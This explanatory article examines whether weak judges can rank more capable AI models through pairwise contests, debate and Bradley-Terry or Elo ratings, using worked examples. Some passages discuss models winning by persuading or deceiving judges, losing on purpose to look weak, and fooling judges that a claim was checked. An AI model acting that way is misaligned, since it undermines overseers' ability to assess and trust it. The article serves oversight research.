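# Can weak overseers rank superhuman AI models by pitting them against each other?

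## The problem and the basic method

Ranking AI models by contest means giving two models the same task, picking a winner, and using many such results to order the models from strongest to weakest. Chess federations have rated players this way for decades. The people comparing AI models often cannot do the tasks themselves, a newer problem that the method addresses. For example, someone who could never have found a certain proof may still have to say which of two models is better at finding proofs. A *weak judge* is a person or model that decides contests between models that are better at the task than the judge is. The models being compared are *contestants*, and each choice of a winner is a *verdict*.

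A weak judge lacks the *ground truth*, meaning the correct answer or real outcome, known independently of anyone's verdict. A judge who had it could rank the models by counting how often each was right. A weak judge's ranking depends instead on whether the contest reveals the better model, even when the judge could not have identified it from the task alone.

### Where people can no longer check

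METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, reached this point with some of its tasks in 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that models usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested on coding and optimization tasks.

Part of the difficulty is measuring how capable the models are. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, counted in the time a human expert needs, at which a model succeeds about half the time. To use it, METR needs tasks that models still sometimes fail and humans who can do them. In March 2026 it was short of hard tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the newest models had nearly exhausted the task suite. METR has since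 added much longer tasks, but capable humans are also scarce. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler, noted that no human succeeded on some tasks, so METR used a rough estimate of the human time instead. That reanalysis found the trend over time robust but the individual horizons much less so. An error in the human times as large as the ordinary spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

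Models have not surpassed experts at every kind of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work tasks at the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. METR's staff could also grade evaluations that models had designed. Newer models came out "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year before, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review. Experts can still grade this sort of work directly, so an indirect method is needed only where models have surpassed them.

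### Why compare instead of grade

To grade an answer 7 out of 10, a judge has to know what a 10 looks like, and nobody knows that for a task no human has done well. A judge can compare two answers without such a standard. People who would struggle to rank a large set of wines can usually say which of two they prefer. Psychologists recognized this advantage long before AI, and in 1927 L. L. Thurstone built a theory of measurement on paired judgments.

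Comparing may also be easier than solving. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much a human can contribute. Humans can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They cannot do others but can recognise when they are done well, such as a backflip by a robot whose controls no person could operate. For harder tasks still, humans cannot tell a good answer from a bad one even with an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle to spot.

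The robot's backflips are easy to rank because a judge can watch two attempts and pick the better one, even if the judge could not have produced either. Comparing helps less when a flaw is subtle. A judge who cannot see the mistake in a proof will not see it more easily next to a correct proof, unless something in the contest draws attention to the mistake.

### Three kinds of contest

In the simplest contest, two models answer the same question separately, and a judge reads both answers and picks one. Chatbot Arena, a public website, collects such verdicts from human visitors. Many other leaderboards use a language model as the judge because it costs less, as Kargi and Salinas (2026) describe in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*. The result depends only on the judge's opinion, and neither model can point out an error that the judge overlooks.

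In a *debate*, two models argue for different answers before a judge who knows less than they do, and the judge then declares a winner. In the version Irving and colleagues proposed, both models see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one side can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

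When two models play Go, the rules determine the winner, and the judge only has to apply them. Irving and colleagues point out that an amateur who watches two professionals play can conclude that the winner is probably the better player, even if the amateur can't evaluate any of the moves. They regard the game itself as a kind of debate. A novice cannot judge an opening move by AlphaZero, a superhuman Go program, but a second copy of AlphaZero can respond with a countermove, and the two can keep playing until the game ends and the novice can count the score. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) makes the same connection but notes that few problems come in the form of a two-player game. Writing a policy memo produces no final score, so someone who wants to use Go to rank models at writing memos must also show that skill at Go correlates with skill at memos.

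For some tasks, a program can check the answer, so overseers need neither a game nor a judge. A proof assistant, for example, checks every step of a formal proof, even if its user knows little mathematics. Executable tests do much the same for code. Overseers can rank models on these tasks by counting successes, as long as the formal statement matches the theorem people care about and the tests cover what matters.

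Models have also advanced fastest on these tasks. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that where progress is easy to verify, AI agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but that they are significantly weaker at strategic judgment. This pattern arises because developers can train a model intensively on anything a machine can score. Much of models' current lead over people is therefore on tasks that don't need a weak judge. Weak judges matter for tasks where models are ahead of people, or soon may be, and no program can check the result.

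### Why a debate might help the judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei of OpenAI proposed debate as a way to train models. Two copies of a model would argue repeatedly, much as game-playing programs play against themselves, and learn from the judge's decisions. The researchers were not trying to rank models, but their reasons for trusting the judge's verdicts partly apply to ranking. Their central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, they hope play will settle into an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its approach, and that both sides will then tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

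"AI safety via debate" first illustrates the method with a choice of holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. Any one of these statements would have convinced an inattentive judge, but each time the opponent supplies the missing fact. The debate ends when one side gives up because it sees no way to change the judge's mind. The judge hears only the line of argument that decides the choice, not every reason for and against each destination.

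A second example shows how far this method could extend a judge's abilities. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number. Alice states the total and the total for the lower half of the range, which implies a total for the upper half. If her overall total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. For a range of a billion, about thirty such steps lead to a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge can therefore settle a dispute about a billion numbers just by adding, subtracting and testing one of them. Alice can be sure of not being caught only if she gives the right total at the start.

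Irving and colleagues generalise this into a theorem about a judge who can do only quick computations, meaning those whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the question. Such a judge can settle any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify, by checking answers directly. The same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, by refereeing a debate between perfect players. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and leave it to experiment whether human judges and real models behave this way. Their own experiment was small and used images of handwritten digits. Later researchers have run debates over text with human and model judges.

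The theorem assumes that both sides play perfectly, but people rank models because the models differ in ability. A strong debater with a wrong answer can beat a weak debater with the right one if the weak debater fails to find the refutation. If sides are assigned at random over many questions, these wins might still favour the more capable model, and the ranking could be right even if many individual verdicts were wrong. But they might instead favour a model that is only better at arguing.

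### From wins to ratings

The usual way to turn verdicts into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who presented it in 1952. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had worked out much of it in the 1920s. The model gives each contestant one positive number, its strength. If contestant A has strength *a* and contestant B has strength *b*, then

```
P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)
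```

A contestant of strength 2 therefore beats a contestant of strength 1 two times in three. The formula's main assumption is that a single number per contestant is enough. It cannot represent a *cycle*, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

Chess players know the same idea in other units. Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised a rating system that the United States Chess Federation took up in 1960 and the World Chess Federation in 1970. In its modern form an Elo *rating* is the logarithm of a strength, stretched so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

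```
R(A) = 1500 + 400 × log10(a)

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))
```

A 100-point lead gives the stronger side a 64% chance of winning, a 200-point lead 76%, and a 400-point lead 91%. The 1500 is a convention. Kargi and Salinas, who use this scale for language models, note that only differences between ratings are meaningful. Those differences are valid only within the pool of contestants used to calculate them.

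Suppose three models meet in pairs, 30 contests to a pair, with these results:

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | – | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| Model B | 8 | – | 22 | 30 |
| Model C | 8 | 8 | – | 16 |

Zermelo's procedure finds the strengths that make this table most probable. It starts by giving every model a strength of 1, then corrects the strengths in rounds. In each round, it takes the number of contests between a model and each opponent, divides it by the pair's combined current strength, and adds up the results. The model's new strength is its total wins divided by that sum. In the first round, each opponent adds 30/2 = 15, so every sum is 30, and the new strengths are 44/30 = 1.47 for A, 30/30 = 1 for B and 16/30 = 0.53 for C. Further rounds move the strengths towards the proportions 4 to 2 to 1. Only the proportions matter,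 so the strengths can be set at 2, 1 and 0.5, which makes the ratings about 1620 for A, 1500 for B and 1380 for C.

We can check the answer by putting the strengths back into the formula. It predicts that A will win 20 of 30 contests against B and 24 of 30 against C. That makes 44 wins, which matches A's actual total, and the totals for B and C match too. The results for each pair differ slightly from the predictions, since A actually beat each opponent 22 times. With 30 contests per pair, chance easily accounts for gaps of that size. Larger or more regular gaps would suggest that each model needs more than one number.

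If model A leads model B by 120 Elo points, A wins about two-thirds of their contests, but the lead doesn't measure how much more capable A is. Lewis (2026) argues similarly in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* that a higher benchmark score is fair evidence that one model is better than another, but that a small gain in score could hide a large gain in capability, or the reverse. A given Elo lead does at least always correspond to the same win rate, but the verdicts can't show how much that lead matters outside the contest.

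### What a rating may measure

A rating summarises how often a model wins before a certain judge against certain opponents, but people who consult rankings usually want to know how skilled the model is at the task. In Go these are nearly the same, because the only way to win is to play better Go.

When a judge decides the contests, a model can also rise in the ranking by appealing to the judge. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) raised this concern about the debate proposal, questioning whether humans can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception. Rankings can drift away from skill even without deception, because model judges tend to favour longer answers and answers that resemble their own. Kargi and Salinas cite Gemini-2.5's results on Arena-Hard, a leaderboard that scores models by their win rate against a fixed opponent.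 The model won 79% of its contests and ranked second with one judge, but won 49% and ranked eighth with another. Its skill at the tasks cannot depend on who is judging, so the judge must have strongly affected at least one of those positions.

Winning is much less closely tied to alignment (whether a model pursues what its developers and users intend) than to ability, though some people hope to infer both from a ranking. A Go rating carries almost no information about a player's intentions. The problem remains in debate, which was designed to reward honesty. If telling the truth wins debates, a model that cares only about winning will tell the truth too, and the judge will see the same statements from it as from a model that values honesty for its own sake. A model that wants to look weak can also lose on purpose. A ranking could therefore order models correctly by ability without helping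 the judge decide which of them to trust.

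## Turning verdicts into ratings

### Fitting all the verdicts at once

The procedure that turned 44, 30 and 16 wins into ratings is one way of finding a *maximum-likelihood* fit. For any set of strengths, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability for every verdict that the judge returned. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole record, and the best fit is the set of strengths that makes it highest. Programs add logarithms instead, because a product of thousands of probabilities is too small for a computer to store:

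```
log-likelihood = sum over all verdicts of log P(winner beats loser)
```

A sum is the same in any order, so it makes no difference to the ratings which contest came first.

A model that has won all its contests has no best-fitting strength, because a higher one always fits better. Kargi and Salinas keep its rating finite by subtracting a small penalty on extreme strengths from the log-likelihood. They also count a tie as half a win for each side, as Chatbot Arena does. Ties made up 20.4% of the nearly 1.4 million Arena comparisons in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), which also tries formulas that give ties their own probability. Counting ties as half wins pulls the two models' ratings together, which is right if their answers were equally good, but a weak judge may also call a tie because it cannot tell which answer is better.

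A chain of contests must connect every pair of models. Without one, the results don't determine the gap between two models' ratings, so ratings from separate pools cannot be compared.

### Updating after each match

Chess federations do not refit every game ever played whenever somebody wins. They adjust the two players' ratings after each game:

```
new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)
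```

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The expected result is the win probability implied by the current ratings. K, usually between 10 and 40, sets how much one game can change a rating.

Suppose two models start at 1500, K is 32, and each beats the other once. If A wins first, A gains 16 points and B loses 16. B is now rated lower, so its win in the second contest earns about 17.5 points and it finishes 3 points ahead. If B wins first, A finishes 3 points ahead. A maximum-likelihood fit gives them equal ratings in both cases.

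Three points hardly matter, but over a long record the effect can reorder closely matched models. One remedy, used in *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026), is to shuffle the matches many times and combine the results, but this may not be enough. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) found that Elo rankings of language models had still not settled after more than 1,000 shuffles and depended heavily on K.

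*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) shows that each Elo update is a small step uphill, based on one verdict, on the same log-likelihood that the maximum-likelihood fit maximizes. If K shrinks as matches accumulate, the ratings approach that fit. Chess federations have a reason not to shrink K too far, because players improve and old games should count for less. A model with fixed weights does not improve between matches, so its early results need no discount.

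Most leaderboards for this sort of contestant fit all the verdicts together. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the site moved from Elo's update to Bradley-Terry because Bradley-Terry gives better statistical estimates. *SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing models on questions about scientific literature, made the same choice because Elo ratings depend on the order in which the verdicts are processed.

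The evidence is mixed. Daynauth and colleagues found Elo better than Bradley-Terry at predicting unseen Arena contests, with scores of 0.90 and 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when the verdicts implied an order among three models, Bradley-Terry preserved it more often (77% of such trios, against 68% for Elo). *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) tested the methods against ground truth, using five benchmarks with known answers. It measured *Kendall's distance*, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in opposite order. Averaged over the benchmarks, Bradley-Terry ordered about 10% of pairs wrongly, win rates 11%, and Elo 14%. These results are a good reason to prefer Bradley-Terry when the goal is to rank models rather than predict the next match.

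### Which pairs to compare

With *m* models and *n* questions, comparing every pair on every question takes *nm*(*m* − 1)/2 verdicts. For 500 questions, twenty models require 95,000 verdicts and forty require 390,000. The number of verdicts doubles if the judge sees each pair of answers in both orders.

| Design | Verdicts for 20 models and 500 questions | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 95,000 | Cost grows with the square of the number of models |
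| Random quarter of the pairs | about 24,000 | Wider margins of error |
| Swiss pairing, five rounds | 25,000 | Early verdicts decide later opponents |
| One fixed opponent | 9,500 | The ranking depends on the opponent |

Randomly sampling the comparisons seems to cause little loss of accuracy. On their two largest benchmarks, Remeli and Hardt collected 20–30% of the possible comparisons, and the rankings matched the ground truth about as well as on the benchmarks where they collected every comparison.

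Swiss pairing, which comes from chess, matches contestants with similar scores. *SABER-Math* (2026) uses it to rank 150 documents with a language model as judge. Pairings in the first round are random. After each round, a program sorts the documents by wins, shuffles those with equal scores, and pairs each with the closest available opponent it has not yet met. A document sits out the round if no such opponent remains. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) runs a similar tournament among debaters. The number of rounds is the base-2 logarithm of the number of players, rounded up, so twenty players need five rounds instead of the nineteen it would take for everyone to play everyone else.

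Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, adapted the idea for adding a model to an existing leaderboard. Their method resembles a binary search. It compares the new model with an opponent, updates the ratings, and picks the next opponent from near the model's new position. The resulting rankings agreed with human preferences almost exactly as well as rankings from comparing every pair of models. They also tested the design that needs the fewest comparisons, in which every model faces the same opponent. Only four of their twenty models kept the same rank regardless of which model was the opponent.

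Chatbot Arena chooses pairs of models by how much one more verdict would narrow the margin of error. Chiang and colleagues divide each verdict's weight by the probability of choosing that pair. Without this correction, the pairs the site sampled most often would influence the ratings most. Rankings that ignore such imbalances can be badly wrong, as discussed under the second assumption below.

### What the ratings assume

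To read fitted ratings as a ranking of skill, an overseer has to make five assumptions. The first is that each contestant has a single level of strength. If a model is good at mathematics and poor at law, its rating will depend on the mix of questions. The assumption also fails when results form a cycle, with A usually beating B, B usually beating C, and C usually beating A.

Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry formula on eight sets of results, including chess, Go, tennis and about 1.5 million Chatbot Arena contests. They used half of each set to construct extra terms, then checked whether adding these terms to the formula improved its fit to the other half. If Bradley-Terry were exactly right, the terms could help only by chance. They helped in all eight sets, though a test with over a million verdicts can detect very small departures from the formula. On the Arena data, ratings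 with several numbers per model predicted results no better than ordinary Elo, so using one number per model seems to lose little there.

The second assumption is that the chance of winning depends only on the difference in strengths. If C beats E 99% of the time, and D and E are almost equal, then C must also beat D about 99% of the time. Real contestants need not behave like this. Tang and colleagues give an example with five players, here called A to E, who have a clear true order: A, B, C, D, E. Only four of the ten possible pairs meet:

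| Pair that meets | First player's win rate |
|---|---|
| A and B | 99% |
| B and D | 70% |
| D and E | 51% |
| C and E | 99% |

The formula gives C a very high rating for winning 99% of its contests against E, and places B only a little above D. C is therefore rated about 640 Elo points above B, although B would win 60% of contests between them. With 10,000 simulated games, the margins of error were far too small to cast doubt on this incorrect order. Spreading contests evenly over all pairs prevents this error. Tang and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry then ranks players by average win rate, which gives the right order whenever a stronger player does at least as well as a weaker one against every opponent.

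Third, the verdicts must be independent, meaning that an error in one does not make the same error more likely in another. Researchers often estimate the margin of error by resampling the verdicts at random, refitting the ratings, and repeating this a hundred times or more. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) does so 200 times and states that its intervals treat the verdicts as independent. Verdicts on the same question usually aren't independent. If a question contains a trap that the judge misses, the judge may make the same mistake for every pair that answers it. Suppose 10,000 verdicts cover only 100 questions, and verdicts on the same question have a correlation of 0.1. The true margin of error is then about 3.3 times the one calculated by assuming independence. Resampling whole questions instead of single verdicts corrects for this correlation, but not for an error that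 the judge makes on every question.

The fourth assumption is that the judge applies the same standard to every pair. If a judge checked the reasoning when two answers were short but went by tone when they were long, the fit would combine two different measurements as if they were one. The standard also shifts if the judge favours models from its own family, or whichever answer comes first. Xu, Ruis and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-Turbo as a judge of trios of models, most of them better than it at following instructions. On over 96% of the instructions, at least one of its preferences within the trio changed when they swapped the order of the answers. Averaging over both orders removes this bias, but GPT-3.5-Turbo's averaged preferences tended to fall near 50%, which leaves little to rank by. GPT-4-Turbo usually kept a clear preference after averaging.

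The last assumption, which is not part of the formula, is that the better model wins more often despite the judge's mistakes. An overseer who wants to rank models by skill relies on this assumption. It is plausible when the judge can check the answers, but a judge who cannot check them has to decide on some other basis, which may favour the worse model.

### An illustration: when the judge can verify too little

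The figures in this example are invented. Model A is more capable than model B, but B is more persuasive. The judge can verify a share *v* of their contests, and there it picks A 90% of the time. In the remaining contests it picks A only 30% of the time, because B argues better. A's overall win rate is

```
0.9v + 0.3(1 − v) = 0.3 + 0.6v
```

| Share the judge can verify | A's win rate | Fitted ratings |
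|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | B ahead by 147 |
| 0.2 | 42% | B ahead by 56 |
| 1/3 | 50% | Level |
| 0.5 | 60% | A ahead by 70 |
| 1 | 90% | A ahead by 382 |

Below one-third, the order flips. The judge may still be excellent on everything it can verify.

Collecting more verdicts makes matters worse. *RankJudge* (2026) gives the usual 95% margin of error on the Elo scale, which for two contestants, *n* verdicts and a win rate *p* reduces to

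```
1.96 × (400 / ln 10) / √(n × p × (1 − p))
```

At *v* = 0.2, a hundred verdicts would typically put B 56 points ahead, give or take 69, and a careful overseer would conclude that the contest was undecided. Ten thousand verdicts would typically show the same lead, give or take 7. *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* offers a rule of thumb that a gap of 50 to 150 points is a noticeable difference in quality, and B's lead would meet that standard too.

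The fit doesn't reveal the problem either. With two models, a single gap in strength can reproduce any win rate exactly. Adding more models may not help. If the judge goes entirely by persuasion, and persuasiveness is a single trait, the Bradley-Terry formula can describe every win rate perfectly with persuasiveness in place of skill. Chiang and colleagues use a type of interval that remains valid when the formula fits badly, but it surrounds the score that best describes the verdicts, and here that score puts B first.

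The order flips because the judge's guesses lean towards the less capable model. If the judge instead tossed a coin whenever it could not verify, A's win rate would be 0.5 + 0.4*v*, which is above half for any *v* greater than zero. At *v* = 0.2, A would win 58% of contests and lead by 56 points. Random guessing only shrinks the gaps without changing the order, and the overseer can make up for that with more verdicts. Experiments are needed to find out how often the less capable model is more persuasive.

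If the overseer knew which contests the judge could verify, it could fit ratings to those alone, and A would come out well ahead. This requires a reliable record of what the judge checked, because a persuasive model may also convince the judge that a claim has been checked when it hasn't. Skill on verifiable questions must also carry over to the rest. The share *v* is likely to fall as models take on harder work, because a judge can verify less of it. A procedure that ranked last year's models correctly can therefore fail on this year's, even if the judge hasn't changed.

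### Estimating how reliable each judge is

An overseer with several judges might hope to find out from the verdicts which of them to believe. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add one number per judge to the Bradley-Terry formula:

```
P(judge k picks i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γk × (si − sj)))
```

Here *si* and *sj* are the models' strengths on a logarithmic scale, and γ*k* measures how sharply judge *k* responds to a difference between them. In one experiment the fitted γ was 3.5 for kimi-k2-thinking-turbo and 0.046 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. If two models differ by one unit of strength, the first judge picks the stronger one 97% of the time and the second 51%. Verdicts from the second judge therefore have almost no effect on the ranking. Setting every γ to 1 gives the ordinary formula.

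The program estimates the strengths and the γs together by maximum likelihood, without using any correct answers. Xu, Tan and colleagues prove that, once a convention fixes the scale, only one set of values can produce a given pattern of win rates. They also prove that, as verdicts accumulate, the estimates converge on the true values and their errors follow a bell curve, which justifies the usual margins of error. The proofs assume that the formula is correct, that every judge has some chance of seeing every pair, and that the judges' errors are independent once their γs are known.

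Ignoring differences between judges can bias the ratings even under these favourable conditions. In simulations where some judges were sharper than others, the new model's 95% intervals contained the true strength about 95% of the time. Ordinary Bradley-Terry intervals contained it less often as the number of verdicts grew, because they narrowed around biased estimates.

On real data the gains are harder to interpret. With six poor judges and two good ones, weighting raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92 (1 would mean identical order). But the reference came from applying the same weighted method to the full set of verdicts, so the gain shows that the method needs less data, not that its ranking is right. Human votes on Chatbot Arena provide a better comparison, and there the correlation rose from 0.970 to 0.996. The weighted ranking also moved GPT-4 from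 third place to first, which Xu, Tan and colleagues present as a correction. But GPT-4 scored 0.728 and the runner-up 0.725, with intervals about 0.4 wide, so the verdicts give little reason to rank one above the other.

Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, arrived at nearly the same formula, but they use each judge's stated probability instead of only its choice. If judge *k* gives a probability *p* that text *i* is better than text *j*, that comparison contributes

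```
p × log(q) + (1 − p) × log(1 − q),   where q = 1 / (1 + e^(−(si − sj) / σk))
```

to the log-likelihood. A small σ*k* marks a sharp judge, so it plays the part of 1/γ*k*. Without the σs, this fit is equivalent to averaging the judges' probabilities first, which gives a careless judge as much say as a careful one.

Their main test had eight small language models judge summaries of news articles. The rank correlation with human scores was 0.45 when they averaged probabilities, 0.49 when they fit Bradley-Terry to those probabilities, and 0.505 when the fit also included a σ for each judge. This last method did about as well as a version that used human scores to calibrate the judges. Most of the improvement over averaging came from the Bradley-Terry fit rather than from adding a σ for each judge. The test also ranked texts, most of which a person can assess by reading, rather than models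 that outperform their judges.

Qian and colleagues found that judges with a smaller σ agreed more with people, with a correlation of 0.72. The correlation with internal consistency, meaning how rarely a judge's preferences formed a cycle, was higher at 0.90. A judge that always prefers the longer summary will never produce a cycle, so a judge can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong.

### Why a shared error looks like reliability

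In Xu, Tan and colleagues' formula, the win probabilities depend only on γ multiplied by the difference in strengths. Reversing the sign of every strength and every γ therefore reverses the ranking but leaves each probability unchanged, so we cannot tell from the verdicts which ranking is right. Xu, Tan and colleagues choose between the two by requiring every γ to be positive, which amounts to assuming that no judge systematically prefers the worse model. They state that γ is not "a measure of objective correctness".

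We can see the effect by adding judges to the invented example. Five judges can't verify anything, and each picks A 30% of the time. A sixth can verify everything and picks A 90% of the time. All six return the same number of verdicts. Since no γ can be negative, the fit can either rank B first, which matches the five judges exactly and treats the sixth's verdicts as coin tosses, or rank A first, which matches the sixth and treats the other five's verdicts as coin tosses. Ranking B first has the higher likelihood, so the fit gives the only judge who knows the answers a γ near zero and rates the five who were fooled as reliable.

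With four fooled judges instead of five, the second option wins and the method recovers the right order. A minority that strongly favours one model can outweigh a majority that slightly favours the other. Qian and colleagues make the same point in favour of their own version. But strong preferences count for more even when they are mistaken. If B were persuasive enough that fooled judges picked A only 20% of the time, two of them would outweigh the judge who could verify everything.

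These methods work best when judges make different mistakes, because careless judges can then be identified by comparing them with a ranking that most judges partly track. Language models trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes. For example, they may all find the same bad argument convincing. Xu, Tan and colleagues leave correlated errors to future work. Qian and colleagues call the problem fundamental because, without ground truth, nobody can tell a consistent, biased majority from a correct minority.

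### Correcting for style and self-preference

When overseers can name a bias and measure it, they can put it into the formula. Remeli and Hardt add a term for each of five features: the length of an answer, its headers, its bold text, its lists, and whether it comes from the judge's own model family. In logarithmic form,

```
log-odds that A beats B = sA − sB
                          + w1 × length + w2 × headers + w3 × bold
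                          + w4 × lists + w5 × same family
```

where each feature compares A's answer with B's. The program estimates the weights *w* together with the strengths. Suppose that, between equally good models, the longer answer wins 60% of the time. A model that usually writes more would then gain up to 70 Elo points from length alone. With the length term in place, the formula attributes those extra wins to *w1*, and the model's strength no longer includes them.

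Controlling for length works only if the relative length of the two models' answers varies within each pairing. When the model that usually writes more sometimes gives the shorter answer, the program can measure how the verdicts change. If one model always writes twice as much as every other, no calculation can separate the effects of its length and its skill. Xu, Ruis and colleagues also fit a length-controlled version of Bradley-Terry, and take the weights from an existing leaderboard instead of estimating them.

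A correction can also remove too much. Some answers are longer because they are more complete, and a judge may be right to prefer them. Remeli and Hardt found that their corrections changed the rankings only slightly on questions with known answers.

Biases are harder to correct when nobody can measure them. A program can count headers, but it can't measure how convincing a false argument is unless someone already knows the argument is false. In the invented example, a length term would help if B persuaded the judge by writing more. But if A and B wrote answers of the same length and format, and B's errors were harder to notice, all five terms would be zero and B would keep its 56-point lead.

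## Having a weak judge compare answers

Researchers can test whether a weak judge's guesses favor the more accurate models by using questions whose answers they know and the judge does not. They rank the models once by the judge's verdicts and once by accuracy, then check how closely the two rankings agree. Remeli and Hardt ran the most direct test of this kind, but their results have no bearing on alignment because accuracy measures capability.

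### Ranking models without the answer key

Remeli and Hardt used five benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (hard questions from many subjects), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), GSM8K (school mathematics), BBH (a mixture of reasoning tasks) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). They removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that every model had to write its own answer. They compared between 10 and 27 models on each benchmark. When two models were within one percentage point of each other in accuracy, they left one out, which makes ranking easier. But on GSM8K, putting the omitted models back lowered the rank correlation only from 0.85 to 0.82.

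The main judge was gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. It saw a question and two answers, with a warning that either might be wrong, and picked the answer it judged more likely to be correct. A Bradley-Terry fit turned these choices into ratings. For comparison, the same model marked each answer separately as correct or incorrect, also without the answer key. The table gives Kendall's distance between each method's ranking and the accuracy ranking. The marking figures for the first four benchmarks are approximate because they come from rounded correlations.

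| Benchmark | Models | Pairs misordered by comparing | Pairs misordered by marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12 | 6% | 4.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 10 | 8.9% | 6.5% |
| GSM8K | 27 | 7.4% | 4.5% |
| BBH | 13 | 7.7% | 5% |
| SimpleQA | 11 | 20% | 38.2% |

A random order would get half the pairs wrong on average, so comparing answers worked well on the first four benchmarks. Marking worked slightly better. But gpt-oss-20b was hardly a weak judge on those four, because it would have placed in the top half of the field itself.

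SimpleQA is a better test because the judge answered only 4.9% of the questions correctly, while the contestants scored between 4.4% and 53.8%. Having the judge compare answers put 11 of the 55 pairs of models in the wrong order, while having it mark answers put 21 in the wrong order. With 11 pairs reversed, the Spearman rank correlation cannot exceed about 0.87, which is lower than the correlations above 0.9 reported in the paper's abstract.

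### How much depends on the judge

Remeli and Hardt repeated the test with four more judges. Their results on SimpleQA, converted to Kendall's distance, vary widely:

| Judge | Judge's own accuracy | Pairs misordered by comparing | Pairs misordered by marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.3% | 9% | 2% |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 9.6% | 38% | 16% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 15% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 20% | 38% |
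| phi-4 | 4.5% | 42% | 74% |

For o3, a strong judge, marking worked slightly better than comparing over all five benchmarks. Comparing worked better for three of the four weak judges, and Remeli and Hardt conclude that it is generally the more robust method. But for one of those three the difference was only two percentage points, and for another, phi-4, comparing did little better than a random order. Only the two gpt-oss models produced a useful ranking on SimpleQA by comparing. An overseer could not have identified these two judges from their own scores, because gemma-3-27b-it answered more questions correctly than either.

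Phi-4's results on the other benchmarks make the stronger case for comparing. Averaged over all five benchmarks, phi-4 misordered about 20% of pairs when it compared answers and 48% when it marked them. An overseer who doesn't know how good the judge is therefore risks little by having it compare answers, and may avoid a useless ranking.

On SimpleQA, some of the advantage of comparing answers over marking them with phi-4 may come from how the two tests handled questions that models declined to answer. Claude models declined 36–62% of the questions. Remeli and Hardt removed pairs with a declined answer before comparing, but in the marking test the judge had to recognise such answers itself. Phi-4 marked 77% of them as incorrect, which lowered the scores of models that declined often. The accuracy ranking did not penalise those models, because it counts only attempted questions.

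The exception, gemma-3-27b-it, marked answers poorly but happened to produce a good ranking. It accepted 91% of all attempted answers. It marked only 1–2% of the answers from the three most accurate models as incorrect, although about half of them were. For the three least accurate models, it marked 8–22% as incorrect, although around 90% were. Its few rejections fell mostly on the weakest models, which was enough to put the models roughly in order.

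### Why wrong verdicts can give the right order

Suppose model A answers a share *p*A of the questions correctly and model B a share *p*B. A *discriminative pair* is a pair of answers to one question of which exactly one is correct. Let the judge pick the correct answer in a share *c* of these pairs, and toss a coin when both answers are right or both are wrong. A's win rate is then

```
P(A beats B) = 1/2 + (c − 1/2) × (pA − pB)
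```

The better model wins more often whenever *c* is above one-half. If A is right on 50% of questions and B on 30%, A wins 58% of contests under a judge with *c* = 0.9 and 52% under a judge with *c* = 0.6. The second judge is wrong in two of every five discriminative pairs but still ranks the models correctly, given enough verdicts. It takes about 2,400 independent verdicts to distinguish a 52% win rate from chance at the usual 95% level, compared with about 150 for a 58% win rate.

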